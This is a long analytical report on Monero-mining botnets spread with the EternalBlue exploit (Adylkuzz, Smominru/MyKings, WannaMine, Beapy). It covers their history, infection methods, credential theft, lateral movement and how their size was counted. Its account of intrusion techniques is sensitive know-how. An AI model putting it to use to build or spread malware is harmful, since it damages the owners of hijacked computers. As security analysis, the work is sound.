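# Mining botnets spread with the EternalBlue exploit: size, earnings, persistence and cleanup

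## EternalBlue, Monero mining and the main campaigns

EternalBlue is an attack on a flaw in Windows file-sharing software. The US National Security Agency allegedly developed it, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017. Within weeks, criminals were using it to take over computers and mine Monero on them. Monero is a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom, and ordinary processors could still mine it. The computers that one group controls this way form a botnet, and each computer is called a host. The best-known mining botnets that relied on EternalBlue are Adylkuzz, Smominru (also called MyKings) and WannaMine. Darktrace, a British security company, was still finding MyKings on its customers' networks between March and August 2023.

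### The flaw, the patch and the leak

Windows computers share files and printers through a protocol called Server Message Block (SMB), and those that offer sharing listen on network port 445. Windows mishandled some messages in the oldest version of the protocol, SMBv1. According to Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), the notice for the update that fixed the flaw, an attacker could run code on an SMBv1 server by sending it specially crafted messages. This attack, a form of remote code execution, requires no password and no action by the computer's owner, such as opening an attachment or visiting a website. Anyone who finds a vulnerable machine that accepts SMB traffic from the internet can attack it. Inside an office network, where machines often accept SMB traffic from one another, one infected PC can attack many of the rest.

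Microsoft patched the flaw behind EternalBlue on 14 March 2017, exactly a month before the exploit leaked. Criminals who used EternalBlue therefore depended on computers whose owners had not installed the patch, or whose version of Windows was too old to get it. CCIRC's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Miner Distribution Campaign* (2017), an alert that the Canadian government's cyber incident centre issued on 18 May, pointed readers to the March patch and to a newer one for some of those older systems.

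The Shadow Brokers' release also contained a backdoor called DoublePulsar. EternalBlue gets the attacker onto a machine, and DoublePulsar then lets the attacker load more software onto it. CCIRC warned that a machine carrying DoublePulsar could receive other malware besides a miner, and the same two tools were used for very different crimes. WannaCry, the ransomware that locked files around the world on 12 May 2017, used both. So did Uiwix and EternalRocks, two other pieces of malware that Cisco Talos, Cisco's research group, observed in the weeks around the WannaCry attack.

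Mining malware was spreading through EternalBlue before WannaCry, though almost nobody noticed until afterwards. Researchers at the security company Proofpoint connected a deliberately vulnerable lab machine to the internet to catch WannaCry, but it was repeatedly infected with the miner Adylkuzz instead. Proofpoint's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar* dates the campaign from 2 May at the latest and possibly from 24 April, ten days after the leak. Several large organisations had blamed WannaCry for network problems that Proofpoint later attributed to Adylkuzz, because no ransom note had appeared.

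The 2 May date is firmer than 24 April. For the earlier date, Proofpoint had a sample of the malware and a rise in payments to one of the criminals' accounts, but it was not sure that the sample had arrived through EternalBlue. Its list of samples also includes a version of Adylkuzz from October 2014, so the operators had a working miner long before the leak and may have been spreading it some other way in late April. Cisco Talos also dated Adylkuzz before WannaCry. On either date, criminals were using the leaked tools to spread a miner less than three weeks after the leak.

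### Why Monero

Many computers, rather than a central bank, keep a cryptocurrency's shared ledger of payments. In a process called mining, they compete to add each new batch of transactions by solving a mathematical puzzle. The only way to solve it is to try a vast number of candidate answers, and the first computer to succeed gets newly issued coins. In May 2017, the reward in Monero (XMR) was 7.58 XMR, then worth about $205, according to Proofpoint.

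By then, mining Bitcoin was impractical without dedicated machines. Each attempt at Monero's puzzle had to read and write about two megabytes of memory, which ordinary processors have in their built-in cache but the specialised chips used for Bitcoin lacked. An office PC could therefore mine Monero, though slowly, and a few thousand together could mine it at a respectable rate.

*Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Landscape*, a survey by the security company Secureworks, notes that mining is profitable only while the reward exceeds the cost of hardware and energy. Criminals who mine on hijacked machines pay for neither, which gives them an advantage over honest miners. According to Proofpoint's *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators*, by early 2018 a person could no longer mine Monero effectively on a desktop computer, but a botnet doing the same calculations could still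 be lucrative.

Monero's second attraction was privacy. Anyone can follow a coin from one account to the next on Bitcoin's public ledger, whereas Monero obscures the sender, the recipient and the amount. Proofpoint noted that Monero's use had surged after AlphaBay, an online market for drugs and stolen credit cards, adopted it. Its privacy had limits in those years, though. Secureworks mentions researchers who used public records to analyse the Monero payments that the Shadow Brokers took for their leaked tools.

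Secureworks compared mining with ransomware, which WannaCry's operators used to lock victims' files and demand payment. A ransom can bring in a large sum at once, sometimes over $1 million, but many victims refuse to pay, and the visible damage attracts police attention. Mining needs no decision from the victim, and the machine keeps working, only more slowly. However, each host earns very little per day, so the operators need to control many machines for a long time.

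Besides slowing computers, a miner that uses the whole processor can crash the programs a company depends on. One client of the security company CrowdStrike reported that nearly all of its computers had become unusable.

### Miners, pools and payment addresses

The miner, the program on an infected host, only tries candidate answers, and its hash rate is the number it tries per second. One PC alone might run for years without ever being first to find a valid answer, so miners join a mining pool. The pool hands out portions of the work and divides the rewards according to how much each member has done, so members receive small, steady payments.

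To join a mining pool, a miner needs the pool's network address and a payment address, a long string of characters that identifies a Monero account but not its owner. The criminals put the same payment address into the miner on every host, so the pool credits the work of thousands of computers in different countries to one account.

This arrangement weakens Monero's privacy and is the source of most of what outsiders know about the botnets' income. Some pools display the current hash rate and total paid for any payment address a visitor enters. A researcher who extracts the address from one infected machine can look up the combined earnings of all the hosts that mine to it. Proofpoint did this for Adylkuzz and Smominru. Pool operators can also block reported addresses.

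The operators knew this and changed payment addresses or listed several pools. Payments to one Adylkuzz address dropped suddenly on 11 May 2017, which Proofpoint interpreted as a switch to a new address to keep any single address from accumulating a conspicuous total. Smominru's operators used at least three addresses in turn, changing in September 2017 and again in mid-January 2018. The version of WannaMine that CrowdStrike analyzed had one payment address but listed three pools, presumably so that it could keep mining if one pool blocked it.

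The figures from pools are also incomplete because they cover only the addresses that researchers have found. Proofpoint expected that Adylkuzz had many more than the three it examined. An address does not show how many machines are mining to it, and Secureworks points out that pools are not required to disclose how many miners they serve.

### Botnets and worms

Botnets and worms are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. A botnet is a set of infected computers controlled by one group, usually through command servers, which send out instructions and files. A worm is malware that spreads by using the computers it infects to attack others.

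Adylkuzz was a botnet, not a worm like WannaCry. SonicWall's *Attackers use EternalBlue exploit to enroll Adylkuzz mining botnet* found no ability in the malware to exploit the SMB flaw or spread by itself. The attackers scanned for and broke into computers separately, then installed Adylkuzz. Such a botnet stops growing without the attackers' own scanning machines, whereas each host infected by a worm can infect others, so a worm may keep spreading after its makers have lost interest.

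### The campaigns and their names

Adylkuzz was the first large mining campaign to use the leaked tools, in the spring of 2017. Its operators attacked from rented servers. After infecting a machine, the malware closed its SMB port, which kept rival malware out and may have slowed WannaCry.

Smominru is the largest and longest-lived of the group, and its record is the most confusing. Its operators mined Monero mainly on Windows servers, which they reached through EternalBlue and by guessing passwords. Two teams described it within a week of each other in January 2018. Netlab, the research arm of the Chinese company Qihoo 360, called it MyKings, and Proofpoint, which had been watching the miner since the end of May 2017, called it Smominru. Malpedia's *MyKings Spreader*, an entry in a German research institute's malware catalogue, lists the two reports together. BGD e-GOV CIRT's *Smominru Botnet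 Infected Over 500,000 Windows Machines*, an article from the news site BleepingComputer reposted by Bangladesh's government response team, says the operation has so many names because it was so big that most companies had seen, and named, only a part.

Some of those parts are easy to match up. Proofpoint gave Ismo as another name for the miner and listed Trend Micro's *Miner Uses WMI and EternalBlue To Spread Filelessly* among earlier descriptions of it. That report covers an unnamed miner that appeared in Asia and the Pacific in July 2017. This fits with Trend Micro's later *Uncovering a MyKings Variant Via MDR*, which dates the company's first investigation of MyKings to 2017.

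The link to Hexmen is looser. Guardicore, an Israeli security company, used this name for three sets of attacks on database servers, named Hex, Hanako and Taylor. Its sensors first detected them in March 2017, according to SC Magazine's *Hex-Men Trio using compromised SQL servers to conduct mining, DDoS attacks*. Proofpoint matched only Taylor to Smominru. Harpaz (2019), in *The Massive Propagation Of The Smominru Botnet*, wrote for Guardicore that Hexmen and MyKings were variants of Smominru, and reported a "strong resemblance" between the newest attacks and the earlier ones. Resemblance is weaker evidence than shared servers or payment addresses, because criminals copy each other's tools. By 2019 Smominru also had a worm module, which infected machines downloaded and used to attack others on their networks.

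Szappanos's *MyKings*, a December 2019 study for the security company Sophos, treats MyKings, DarkCloud and Smominru as one botnet and dates its earliest activity to 2016. Szappanos also found that it shared samples and servers with Photominer, an earlier campaign allegedly run by the same people. Gen Digital's *The King is Dead, Long Live MyKings! (Part 1 of 2)*, written by researchers at the antivirus company Avast in 2021, lists the same three names for the botnet and also describes it as active since at least 2016. If both are right, Smominru, like Adylkuzz, was operating before EternalBlue became public, and the leak gave established criminals a better way to break into computers.

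WannaMine came next. crypto.news' *Monero Cryptocurrency Miner Leverages NSA Exploit* credits its discovery to PandaLabs, the laboratory of the Spanish company Panda Security, which reported it on 30 October 2017. Tkachenko (2018), in *WannaMine*, reports that its command servers went down soon afterwards but that the operators had working ones again by January. CrowdStrike's *WannaMine Cryptomining* (2018) describes a worm that tries stolen passwords first and uses EternalBlue if they fail. It keeps much of its code in Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI), a built-in administrative tool, rather than in ordinary files. Smominru also used WMI, and BleepingComputer listed Panda Security and CrowdStrike among the companies that had described parts of the Smominru operation. But CrowdStrike's report on WannaMine doesn't connect the two, and it seems safer to treat them as separate. Cybereason's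 *WannaMine Cryptominer that uses EternalBlue still active* found WannaMine still active after CrowdStrike's report, and Mikhalov (2026), in *WannaMine Cryptominer Analysis*, was still publishing advice on detecting it in January 2026.

Beapy, which some companies track as PCASTLE, is a later worm that struck mostly businesses in China. Symantec's *Beapy* traces at least some infections to an email attachment, after which the malware spread through the victim's network using EternalBlue and stolen passwords. It arrived when illicit mining was in decline, with the attempts Symantec counted falling from 8 million in February 2018 to just under 3 million in March 2019. Coinhive, a service that let websites mine Monero in their visitors' browsers, closed that month. Installed software mines faster than a web page can, which Symantec thought helped explain why some criminals were going back to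 it.

| Campaign | Other names | First sighting | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smominru | MyKings, DarkCloud, Ismo | 2016; spreading with EternalBlue by the end of May 2017 | Netlab (24 January 2018), Proofpoint (31 January 2018); 2016 date from Szappanos and Gen Digital |
| Hexmen (probably linked to Smominru) | Hex, Hanako, Taylor | March 2017 | Guardicore |
| Adylkuzz | none | 2 May 2017, possibly 24 April; an older version in October 2014 | Proofpoint (May 2017) |
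| WannaMine | none | End of October 2017 | PandaLabs (30 October 2017), CrowdStrike (25 January 2018) |
| Beapy | PCASTLE | January 2019 | Symantec |

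## How the botnets found and infected machines

Botnet operators can use EternalBlue both to break into a network from outside and to spread between machines inside it. Adylkuzz's operators used it only from outside. WannaMine used it inside networks, but only on machines it could not log in to. Smominru's operators changed their methods between 2017 and 2019.

### Adylkuzz: a few servers scanning the internet

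In May 2017, Proofpoint connected a lab machine to the internet, and Adylkuzz infected it within 20 minutes. Proofpoint repeated the test several times with the same result, which is the best measure of how fast an exposed computer could be infected.

In the Adylkuzz attack, rented virtual servers scanned the internet for machines that answered on port 445. When EternalBlue worked on one of these machines, the attacking server installed DoublePulsar, which fetched Adylkuzz from a different server. Adylkuzz then downloaded the miner and its instructions from a command server. Proofpoint identified over 20 machines set up to scan and attack, and more than a dozen active command servers.

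A rough calculation suggests that twenty or so attacking machines could find a newly connected computer within 20 minutes. IPv4, the internet's main address system, has about 3.7 billion usable public addresses. Trying each one every 20 minutes takes about three million attempts per second, or 150,000 from each of 20 servers. Scanning software can reach the per-server rate on a well-connected machine, though a cheap rented server might not manage it. Adylkuzz's operators probably needed a lower rate, since they could skip unpromising address ranges, and they may have had servers that Proofpoint never found.

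The 20-minute figure applies only to machines that accept SMB traffic from the internet. The attack would not have reached an office PC behind a firewall that blocks such traffic, and Adylkuzz had no other way to reach it. An infected PC was also no danger to others on its network, because the malware that SonicWall examined could not spread by itself.

Adylkuzz and WannaCry used the same exploit, but WannaCry's attacks came from its victims and Adylkuzz's from the operators' servers. Early descriptions missed this difference. CCIRC described Adylkuzz as spreading "in a similar way" to WannaCry, and Avast's *Meet Adylkuzz* said that it infected PCs the same way. Avast had by then blocked more than 92,000 Adylkuzz attacks on its users, against more than 250,000 by WannaCry. If Proofpoint's account is right, a small group of servers produced over a third as many attacks as a worldwide worm.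 Avast's figures count blocked attempts, and one PC may account for several, so they do not show how many machines either program infected.

### Smominru: from attack servers to a worm module

In January 2018, Smominru still worked much as Adylkuzz had. Proofpoint saw at least 25 machines attacking through EternalBlue, all apparently inside one provider's network. SC Media wrongly reported that the botnet's roughly 526,000 infected computers were carrying out the attacks, and SecurityWeek mistook the 25 machines for members of the botnet.

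Proofpoint did not say whether the criminals had rented the 25 machines or hijacked them. Renting seems more likely, because Smominru's hosts were scattered around the world, with the most in Russia, India and Taiwan, and 25 chosen at random would be very unlikely to all be in one provider's network. The criminals could, however, have hijacked a group of servers at a single hosting company.

Smominru also had ways to infect machines that Adylkuzz lacked. Guardicore had already reported attacks on Microsoft SQL Server, a widely used database program. These attacks used brute force, in which software tries common usernames and passwords until a combination works, and Microsoft's March 2017 patch did nothing to stop them. Proofpoint thought the operators were probably also using EsteemAudit, another exploit from the Shadow Brokers' release, which attacks Windows' remote desktop feature.

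By late 2019 the attackers were guessing passwords for much more than databases. Szappanos lists weak passwords on two database programs, several remote-login services, remote desktop and the servers behind closed-circuit television cameras. In his account, the attackers got in with passwords and then used EternalBlue to help them move around inside. Harpaz treats both as ways of getting in, and describes an attack that begins with EternalBlue. The two accounts came out within three months of each other, so the operators probably used whatever worked on a given machine rather than changing their approach in between.

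The larger change was that infected machines had begun to attack others. Sophos (2019) reports that the operators added EternalBlue to newer versions as a separate program, which the main spreading program downloads and runs. Harpaz describes how a host became an attacker:

1. After the break-in, the host runs a small downloader, which fetches the components needed for scanning networks.
2. The downloader contacts one of the attackers' servers, checks which version of the worm is the latest and installs it.
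3. The worm looks for other machines on the same network and attacks them with EternalBlue and password guessing.

Because of the version check, the operators could add a new way for the worm to spread, or drop one that no longer worked, by changing a file on their own server. According to Sophos' *MyKings jumps on the corona train*, they later simplified the script that EternalBlue runs on a newly attacked machine, and moved the software it downloads from their own servers to a little-known image-hosting website.

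Guardicore gained access to one of the attackers' main servers, so it could see how far the worm had spread inside organisations. Logs on the server listed each host's external and internal network addresses, Windows version and processor load. Guardicore presumably used the addresses to sort the hosts into networks, since the external address identifies an organisation's internet connection and the internal one identifies a particular machine behind it.

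Within one month the worm infected machines in more than 4,900 networks. Many had dozens of infected machines, and the largest, which belonged to an Italian healthcare provider, had 65. Guardicore counted 90,000 infected machines in August 2019, or about 18 per network if both figures cover the same infections. The victims included US universities, medical firms and cybersecurity companies.

These are small numbers for a worm that could attack every machine it could reach. A healthcare provider with 65 infected computers may well own thousands. The logs came from only one of the attackers' servers and may have missed some hosts, but they suggest that Smominru infected many networks and typically only a small part of each.

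It is harder to tell which of the worm's methods infected the most machines. EternalBlue may have played a large role, since 85 percent of the infected machines ran Windows 7 or Windows Server 2008, and a working exploit for those versions was freely available online. But owners who leave an old system unpatched may also leave a weak password on it, and Harpaz describes the spread as "heavily based on weak passwords".

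Infected hosts did some of the attacking, but the operators also had their own servers. More than 20 servers stored the files that Smominru downloaded during an attack. Most were dedicated machines, mainly in the United States, rather than hijacked ones, which Harpaz thought unusual for a botnet.

### WannaMine: stolen passwords before EternalBlue

WannaMine stole passwords, so it mostly did not need to guess them. On each host it ran Mimikatz, a publicly available tool that extracts the login details Windows keeps in memory for people who have signed in. Windows keeps these details so that users do not have to type a password each time they open a shared folder.

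According to a Secureworks analysis reposted by the University of California, San Francisco, the worm then scanned the network for machines it could reach and tried to log in to each one with the details it had stolen. If the login worked, the worm installed itself using ordinary Windows functions, and if it failed, the worm tried EternalBlue. CrowdStrike describes the same order.

This made the worm much harder to stop by patching. EternalBlue fails on a patched machine, but a correct username and password work with or without the patch. Many organisations use one administrator account on a large number of computers, so if an administrator has signed in to a single unpatched PC, the worm can steal the login there and use it on all the others. Something like this may have happened to the CrowdStrike client that lost the use of nearly all its computers, although CrowdStrike did not report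 how many the worm had entered with passwords.

EternalBlue still mattered as a fallback. If nobody with wide access has signed in to a machine, the login details stolen from it may not work on any others, and the worm would need an exploit to spread further.

By August 2019 WannaMine had more ways to use the credentials it stole. *Operation of SMB Vulnerability, Fileless WannaMine*, by the South Korean security company AhnLab, describes four methods of infecting another PC. WannaMine could use EternalBlue, run a command on the other machine through WMI, install a service on it, or place a file in a shared folder reserved for administrators and schedule it to run. Administrators use the last three methods every day, and AhnLab warned that it would be hard to tell an attack from normal administration by network traffic alone.

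WannaMine did not need the password itself to log in. Windows stores passwords in a scrambled form called a hash, and some kinds of login accept the hash in place of the password. A long, complicated password therefore gave no more protection than a weak one if WannaMine could steal the hash.

WannaMine found targets by reading the infected PC's network settings and trying random addresses based on them, so most of its attacks were on nearby addresses. On the oldest versions of Windows it supported, such as Windows XP, the malware mined but did not spread. According to AhnLab, this is likely because those systems lack PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool in which much of the worm was written.

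It is less clear how WannaMine first entered an organisation, and Secureworks did not know. It dated the first sample to about 20 September 2017, more than a month before PandaLabs reported the malware. Few people had submitted copies to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, so Secureworks concluded that the criminals were either attacking a few chosen targets or still developing the worm. CrowdStrike's cases a few months later make the second explanation seem more likely.

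### Beapy and PCASTLE: every route at once

Beapy got into machines in several ways. *Worm-Cryptominer Combo Lets You Game While Using NSA Exploits to Move Laterally*, Budaca's analysis for the security company Bitdefender, traces it to 14 December 2018. That day, attackers took control of the update servers for DriveTheLife, a program that updates hardware drivers, and for several similar programs. Users' computers then downloaded the malware as though it were a normal update.

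Symantec found that some infections came from Excel files attached to emails. Opening one installed DoublePulsar without needing EternalBlue at that stage. The two accounts are compatible, since the operators may well have turned to email after the hijacked updates stopped.

Budaca traced the worm's development almost week by week by comparing successive copies. The December version used only EternalBlue to attack nearby machines. In February 2019 the operators added Mimikatz, a list of common usernames and passwords, and attacks on random internet addresses. Each round of these random attacks covered 1,000 randomly chosen blocks of 256 addresses and tried up to 255 machines at a time. Early in March the operators added attacks on database servers and on machines with public addresses close to the host's own. Seven numbered versions followed between 8 and 21 March.

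Until version 7, a counting error usually crashed the worm after it had infected another machine, so it tended to stop after its first success. Other changes suggest that the operators were measuring their results. From version 8, the worm added a random word to its own file with each new infection, so anyone with a copy could count the steps back towards the start of the chain. Infected machines also reported to the command server whether the worm had got in through EternalBlue, a stolen password or a database login. The operators could therefore have known which method worked best, which defenders could only estimate.

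A second worm, PCASTLE, was written in PowerShell, and some companies use its name for the whole campaign. It attacked the local network and any machines the host was already connected to. Like WannaMine, it tried passwords first and then EternalBlue. Symantec noted that stolen passwords allowed Beapy to spread even to patched machines.

Almost all the Beapy victims Symantec saw were enterprises. More than 80 percent were in China, with others in South Korea, Japan and Vietnam. Dark Reading's *New EternalBlue Family Member Takes Aim at Asian Web Servers* (2019) reported hundreds of affected businesses in China. Symantec had no evidence that the criminals chose particular companies. Enterprises were probably the main victims because the worm spread best where many computers shared a network and a few administrator accounts, which is common in offices and rare in homes.

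Infections may be concentrated in China because of the hijacked updates, which Budaca found reported mainly on Chinese-language sites. The worm's targeting rules did not favour any country or industry, but most of the machines it reached would be in the same organisation or region as the host, so an early cluster of victims would tend to produce more nearby. Infections in India rose sharply with version 9, but Budaca could not tell whether the cause was a separate campaign, better methods or more time to spread.

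Symantec based its percentages on victims among its own customers and did not publish how many machines Beapy infected in each company. Guardicore's count for Smominru is the better guide to how many machines such a worm infects within an organization.

Symantec also followed one attack on a public web server. An early version of Beapy tried EternalBlue and known flaws in three common web-server programs, then attacked computers connected to the server. The attempts began in early February 2019, but Symantec first saw the server contact Beapy's command server on 13 March. That was more than a month, compared with 20 minutes for Proofpoint's unpatched machine in 2017. This is only one case, but it suggests that infection depended heavily on finding a machine with the right weakness.

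### How well the word "worm" fits

| Campaign | Ways in from the internet | Ways of spreading inside a network | Did infected hosts attack others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adylkuzz, May 2017 | EternalBlue, from over 20 attack machines | None found | No |
| Smominru, January 2018 | EternalBlue, from at least 25 attack machines; guessed database passwords | Not described by Proofpoint | Unclear |
| Smominru, August 2019 | EternalBlue; guessed passwords | EternalBlue; guessed passwords | Yes |
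| WannaMine, 2017–2019 | Unknown to Secureworks | Stolen passwords, then EternalBlue | Yes, except on the oldest Windows versions |
| Beapy/PCASTLE, 2018–2019 | Hijacked updates, email, web-server flaws; random internet addresses from February 2019 | EternalBlue; stolen and guessed passwords | Yes |

Adylkuzz was not a worm, and nothing Proofpoint published about Smominru in January 2018 justifies calling that botnet a worm either. WannaMine and the later Smominru were worms, but they spread mostly within networks they had already entered. Beapy after February 2019 was the most like WannaCry, because its infected machines attacked computers across the internet as well as those on their own networks.

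For the first two years, the miners seem to have spread across the internet largely from a few machines that the criminals ran themselves. The evidence is strong for May 2017 and fairly strong for January 2018, when Proofpoint counted the attackers. It is weaker for 2019, when Smominru entered more than 4,900 separate networks in a month, because Harpaz does not say how many of those infections came from the attackers' servers and how many from hosts in other networks. She does mention that a significant share of the attacks came from Western internet providers, including Verizon and Rackspace, but a provider's name does not show whether the attacking machine belonged to a criminal or a victim.

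Inside networks, passwords appear to have mattered at least as much as the exploit. WannaMine and PCASTLE both tried passwords before the exploit, and Harpaz ranked weak passwords above EternalBlue as a cause of Smominru's spread. No one published a count of infections by method, so the exact balance is unknown. In May 2017, a company could keep Adylkuzz out by installing Microsoft's patch or blocking SMB traffic from the internet. Two years later, a company that had patched all but one of its computers could still have many of the others infected if they shared an administrator password with the unpatched one.

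## How many machines they held

Published figures for the size of Smominru range from about 36,000 computers to a million. The botnet did change size, but much of the difference comes from what people counted. Some figures cover the machines that the operators controlled on a given day. Others cover every machine infected at any point during a week, a month or half a year. Attackers add new machines while owners clean or replace infected ones, so a count over a period is normally larger and keeps rising as the period gets longer.

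### The sinkhole count of January 2018

The best-known figure is Proofpoint's count of more than 526,000 Windows hosts, published on 31 January 2018. Proofpoint set up a sinkhole with help from abuse.ch, a Swiss project that tracks malware, and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that collects data on infected computers.

Malware often finds its command server by looking up a domain name to get the server's network address. Defenders who gain control of the name can point it to their own server, called a sinkhole, so that infected machines still using the name connect there instead of to the criminals. The sinkhole records the address each connection came from. This works whichever security software the victim uses, so it covers more machines than one security company's customer data.

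The count of 526,000 could be too low. Proofpoint listed more than a dozen server names that Smominru used but marked only one as sinkholed, so the count would miss any host that never contacted that name. It could also be too high, because Proofpoint did not say whether it counted computers or addresses, or over how many days.

According to Proofpoint's report, the sinkhole had been running for several days when the mining pool banned the operators' payment address at Proofpoint's request, and the operators were using a new address from 14 January. The sinkhole therefore probably started in the first half of January, and the count covers about four weeks at most. SecurityWeek's *Crypto-Mining Botnet Ensnares 500,000 Windows Machines* described the 526,000 as the number infected "to date", which suggests a total since the botnet appeared. A sinkhole cannot give that total, because machines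 cleaned before it started never connect to it.

A Netlab researcher told BleepingComputer that the company put the botnet at around 1 million hosts, about twice Proofpoint's figure, based on different sources. It is hard to give the number much weight without knowing what those sources were, though a sinkhole on one server name could well have missed half of the hosts.

360 Netlab also published a much smaller number, which counts the attackers' addresses rather than their victims. Netlab described MyKings as several smaller botnets. According to SecurityWeek, one of these did the mining, and another, which scanned for victims and spread the malware, could use more than 2,400 addresses. That is about a hundred times the 25 machines that Proofpoint saw attacking through EternalBlue, so the operators probably had far more machines searching for other weaknesses, such as guessable database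 passwords.

### Why addresses are not computers

Most of the later counts are counts of network addresses, and an address can stand for more or less than one computer.

Many internet providers change their customers' IP addresses from time to time. If an infected home PC gets a new address every day, it will appear as eleven machines in an eleven-day count. Servers in data centres usually keep the same address for much longer. Proofpoint believed that most of Smominru's hosts were servers, so changing addresses probably inflated Smominru's count less than they would for a botnet of home PCs.

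Shared addresses have the opposite effect, because all the computers in an office usually reach the internet through one public address. A sinkhole might have recorded all 65 infected machines at the Italian healthcare provider as a single address. Counting internal addresses does not solve the problem, because offices everywhere use the same few ranges, and two PCs in different countries can easily have the same address.

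The two errors may not cancel out. Their sizes depend on how many of the hosts were in homes, offices and data centres, and on how long the count lasted.

### Counts from the attackers' own servers

Three counts from 2019 came from servers on which the criminals collected information about their victims.

The first was by Xavier Mertens, a security consultant who writes for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a group that monitors attacks. *Malicious Script Leaking Data via FTP* (Mertens, 2019) describes a script he found on the last day of 2018 that made each infected machine upload a small text file to the attackers' server. The file's name contained the machine's public and internal addresses. Another program removed the files almost as soon as they arrived, so Mertens could not read them, but he could see most of their names. His program watched the server for two days and collected 35,984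 unique addresses, presumably public ones, since he was able to sort them by country.

Mertens did not name the botnet, but Szappanos later cited his figure as a count of MyKings. Because the count covers only two days, it should be close to the number of machines infected at one time, although it leaves out any that were switched off or did not upload.

IBM X-Force's *Server Misconfigurations Result in Ongoing Theft of Corporate Credentials* describes an operation, probably Smominru, that IBM's researchers discovered in February 2019. Over 11 days they recorded 84,683 unique addresses uploading files to a server. IBM did not name the botnet either, and suggested that a government might be behind it. But the names of the uploaded files gave each machine's public address, internal address, Windows version and processor load, the same four items that Guardicore later found in Smominru's logs.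 The infected machines also received cryptocurrency miners.

If so, the two counts show how much the length of the period matters. IBM's figure is more than twice Mertens's, and the two were probably only a few weeks apart. The botnet may have grown, but the difference doesn't require growth. If it had stayed the same size, about 48,700 addresses that were absent in the first two days would have appeared over the next nine, or 5,400 a day. Some would have belonged to newly infected machines and others to old hosts whose addresses had changed.

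IBM also counted 1,663,156 uploaded files and took the volume as a sign that many devices were infected in each organisation. That is possible, but the uploads alone do not show how many computers were behind each address. There were about 20 files per address on average, and one machine uploading twice a day would have produced 22 in the same period.

### The puzzle of August 2019

Guardicore had a better source, because it had access to one of Smominru's main servers and could see the victims' records over time. Harpaz reports that the botnet infected 90,000 machines during August 2019, at a rate of 4,700 a day. These figures are inconsistent, since 4,700 a day would come to about 146,000 over the full month.

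Reinfections could explain part of the gap. Harpaz found that the worm had reinfected a quarter of its victims, so the daily rate might include every infection while the 90,000 includes each machine only once. But if a quarter of the machines were infected twice, the total would be 112,500 infections, or about 3,600 a day. To reach 4,700 a day, the reinfected machines would need to average three or four infections each within the month. A machine that someone keeps cleaning without patching could be infected that often, but it seems high for an average.

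The log may also have been incomplete. If Guardicore had records for only 19 days of August, both numbers would be right. It was watching a criminals' server, so it could easily have missed some days. But Harpaz says the worm infected more than 4,900 networks "within one month", which suggests that she had a month of data.

A third possibility is that 4,700 was the rate on the busiest day. Kaspersky's *Smominru botnet infects 4,700 new PCs daily* gives the rate as "up to" 4,700, which suggests a peak, but SecurityWeek wrote that the botnet infected around 4,700 new hosts daily during August, which suggests an average. Both were summarising Guardicore's report, so the difference in wording is weak evidence for either reading.

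It's impossible to choose between these explanations without the original logs, and more than one may be true. If the 90,000 covers the whole of August, the average was about 2,900 new machines a day. If that lower rate is correct, using the higher one to project the botnet's growth over a year would overstate it by more than half a million machines.

The average of about 18 infected machines per network is uncertain too. Schick (2019), writing about the same Guardicore data, gives an average of at least three. The figures may differ because the 4,900 networks include only those in which the worm had infected several machines, while most of the 90,000 machines were isolated victims. If so, 18 is much too high, and the typical network had only a few infected machines.

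Harpaz describes the 90,000 as the machines infected during August, so it is not the number of hosts that Smominru had on any one day. It includes machines that owners cleaned before the month ended, and it may leave out machines infected in July or earlier that were still mining.

### Sophos: hosts at one time and over a period

In late 2019, Szappanos of Sophos put the botnet at about 45,000 hosts. He had seen about 43,900 unique public addresses on infected machines, plus 10,973 internal addresses. He left the internal addresses out of his main count because he was less confident that each was a separate computer, and the total of 45,000 has room for only about a tenth of them.

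Szappanos called his data consistent with Mertens's figure of 35,984, and both found the most infected machines in China, Taiwan and Russia. The agreement is encouraging because the counts were almost a year apart. However, the statistics have no stated period, so it is unclear whether all 43,900 machines were infected at once.

In 2020, Sophos reported that the botnet had around 40,000 unique hosts at a given time, about the same as in the autumn of 2019. Yet it had infected over 175,000 systems between the start of the year and May. If it began the year with 40,000 hosts, it must have gained about 135,000 more in roughly five months while staying about the same size, so new infections were replacing machines that the operators lost.

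That is about 900 new hosts a day, less than a third of the lower rate for August 2019. Smominru may have been spreading more slowly in 2020. Sophos did not explain how it counted, and it may also have seen only part of the botnet, since security companies usually get their data from their customers.

The sources seem to have recorded different mixes of machines. According to Schick, 55 percent of the victims in Guardicore's data ran Windows Server 2008 and 30 percent ran Windows 7. A few months later, Szappanos found Windows 7 on more than 70 percent. The botnet is unlikely to have changed that much in so short a time. One source may have covered more servers and the other more office PCs, or the difference may be partly due to labelling, because Windows 7 and one release of Windows Server 2008 have the same internal version number.

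Sophos also saw hardly any infected machines in China in January and February 2020, although China had topped its list the previous autumn. By May, China was back in the top three. Sophos had no explanation. Many PCs may have been switched off while offices were closed for the new year holiday and then the pandemic. If so, they would have dropped out of the count without anyone cleaning them.

Smominru probably shrank between January 2018, when the count was 526,000 hosts, and two years later, when it was about 40,000. Even the 2019 counts over longer periods, 84,683 addresses in 11 days and 90,000 machines in a month, are far below Proofpoint's, which covered about four weeks at most. But some of the fall may come from a difference in method. Proofpoint's sinkhole received traffic from any host that used the captured name, while the 2019 counts depended on hosts sending information to particular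 servers. The size of the real decline is unknown.

In an article about attacks in 2023, Darktrace wrote that MyKings had been spreading since 2016, "resulting in over 520,000 infections worldwide". This looks like the 2018 count reused as a running total. As a total it would be too low, since Sophos reported another 175,000 infected systems in 2020.

### Estimates from mining power and blocked attacks

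Some estimates divide the hash rate shown by a mining pool by what one computer might contribute. *Mykings僵尸网络新变种已感染超5万台电脑*, an October 2020 article on the Chinese security site FreeBuf, used this method. From a combined rate of 1,000 kilohashes (a million attempts) per second, it estimated that MyKings was mining on more than 50,000 computers.

This implies about 20 attempts per second from each machine, which is low even for an old PC. If the real rate was ten times higher, only 5,000 machines would be needed to produce the same total. The estimate is close to Sophos' 40,000, but that may be a coincidence. The method avoids the problems with network addresses because a pool measures work rather than connections, but it misses infected hosts that aren't mining.

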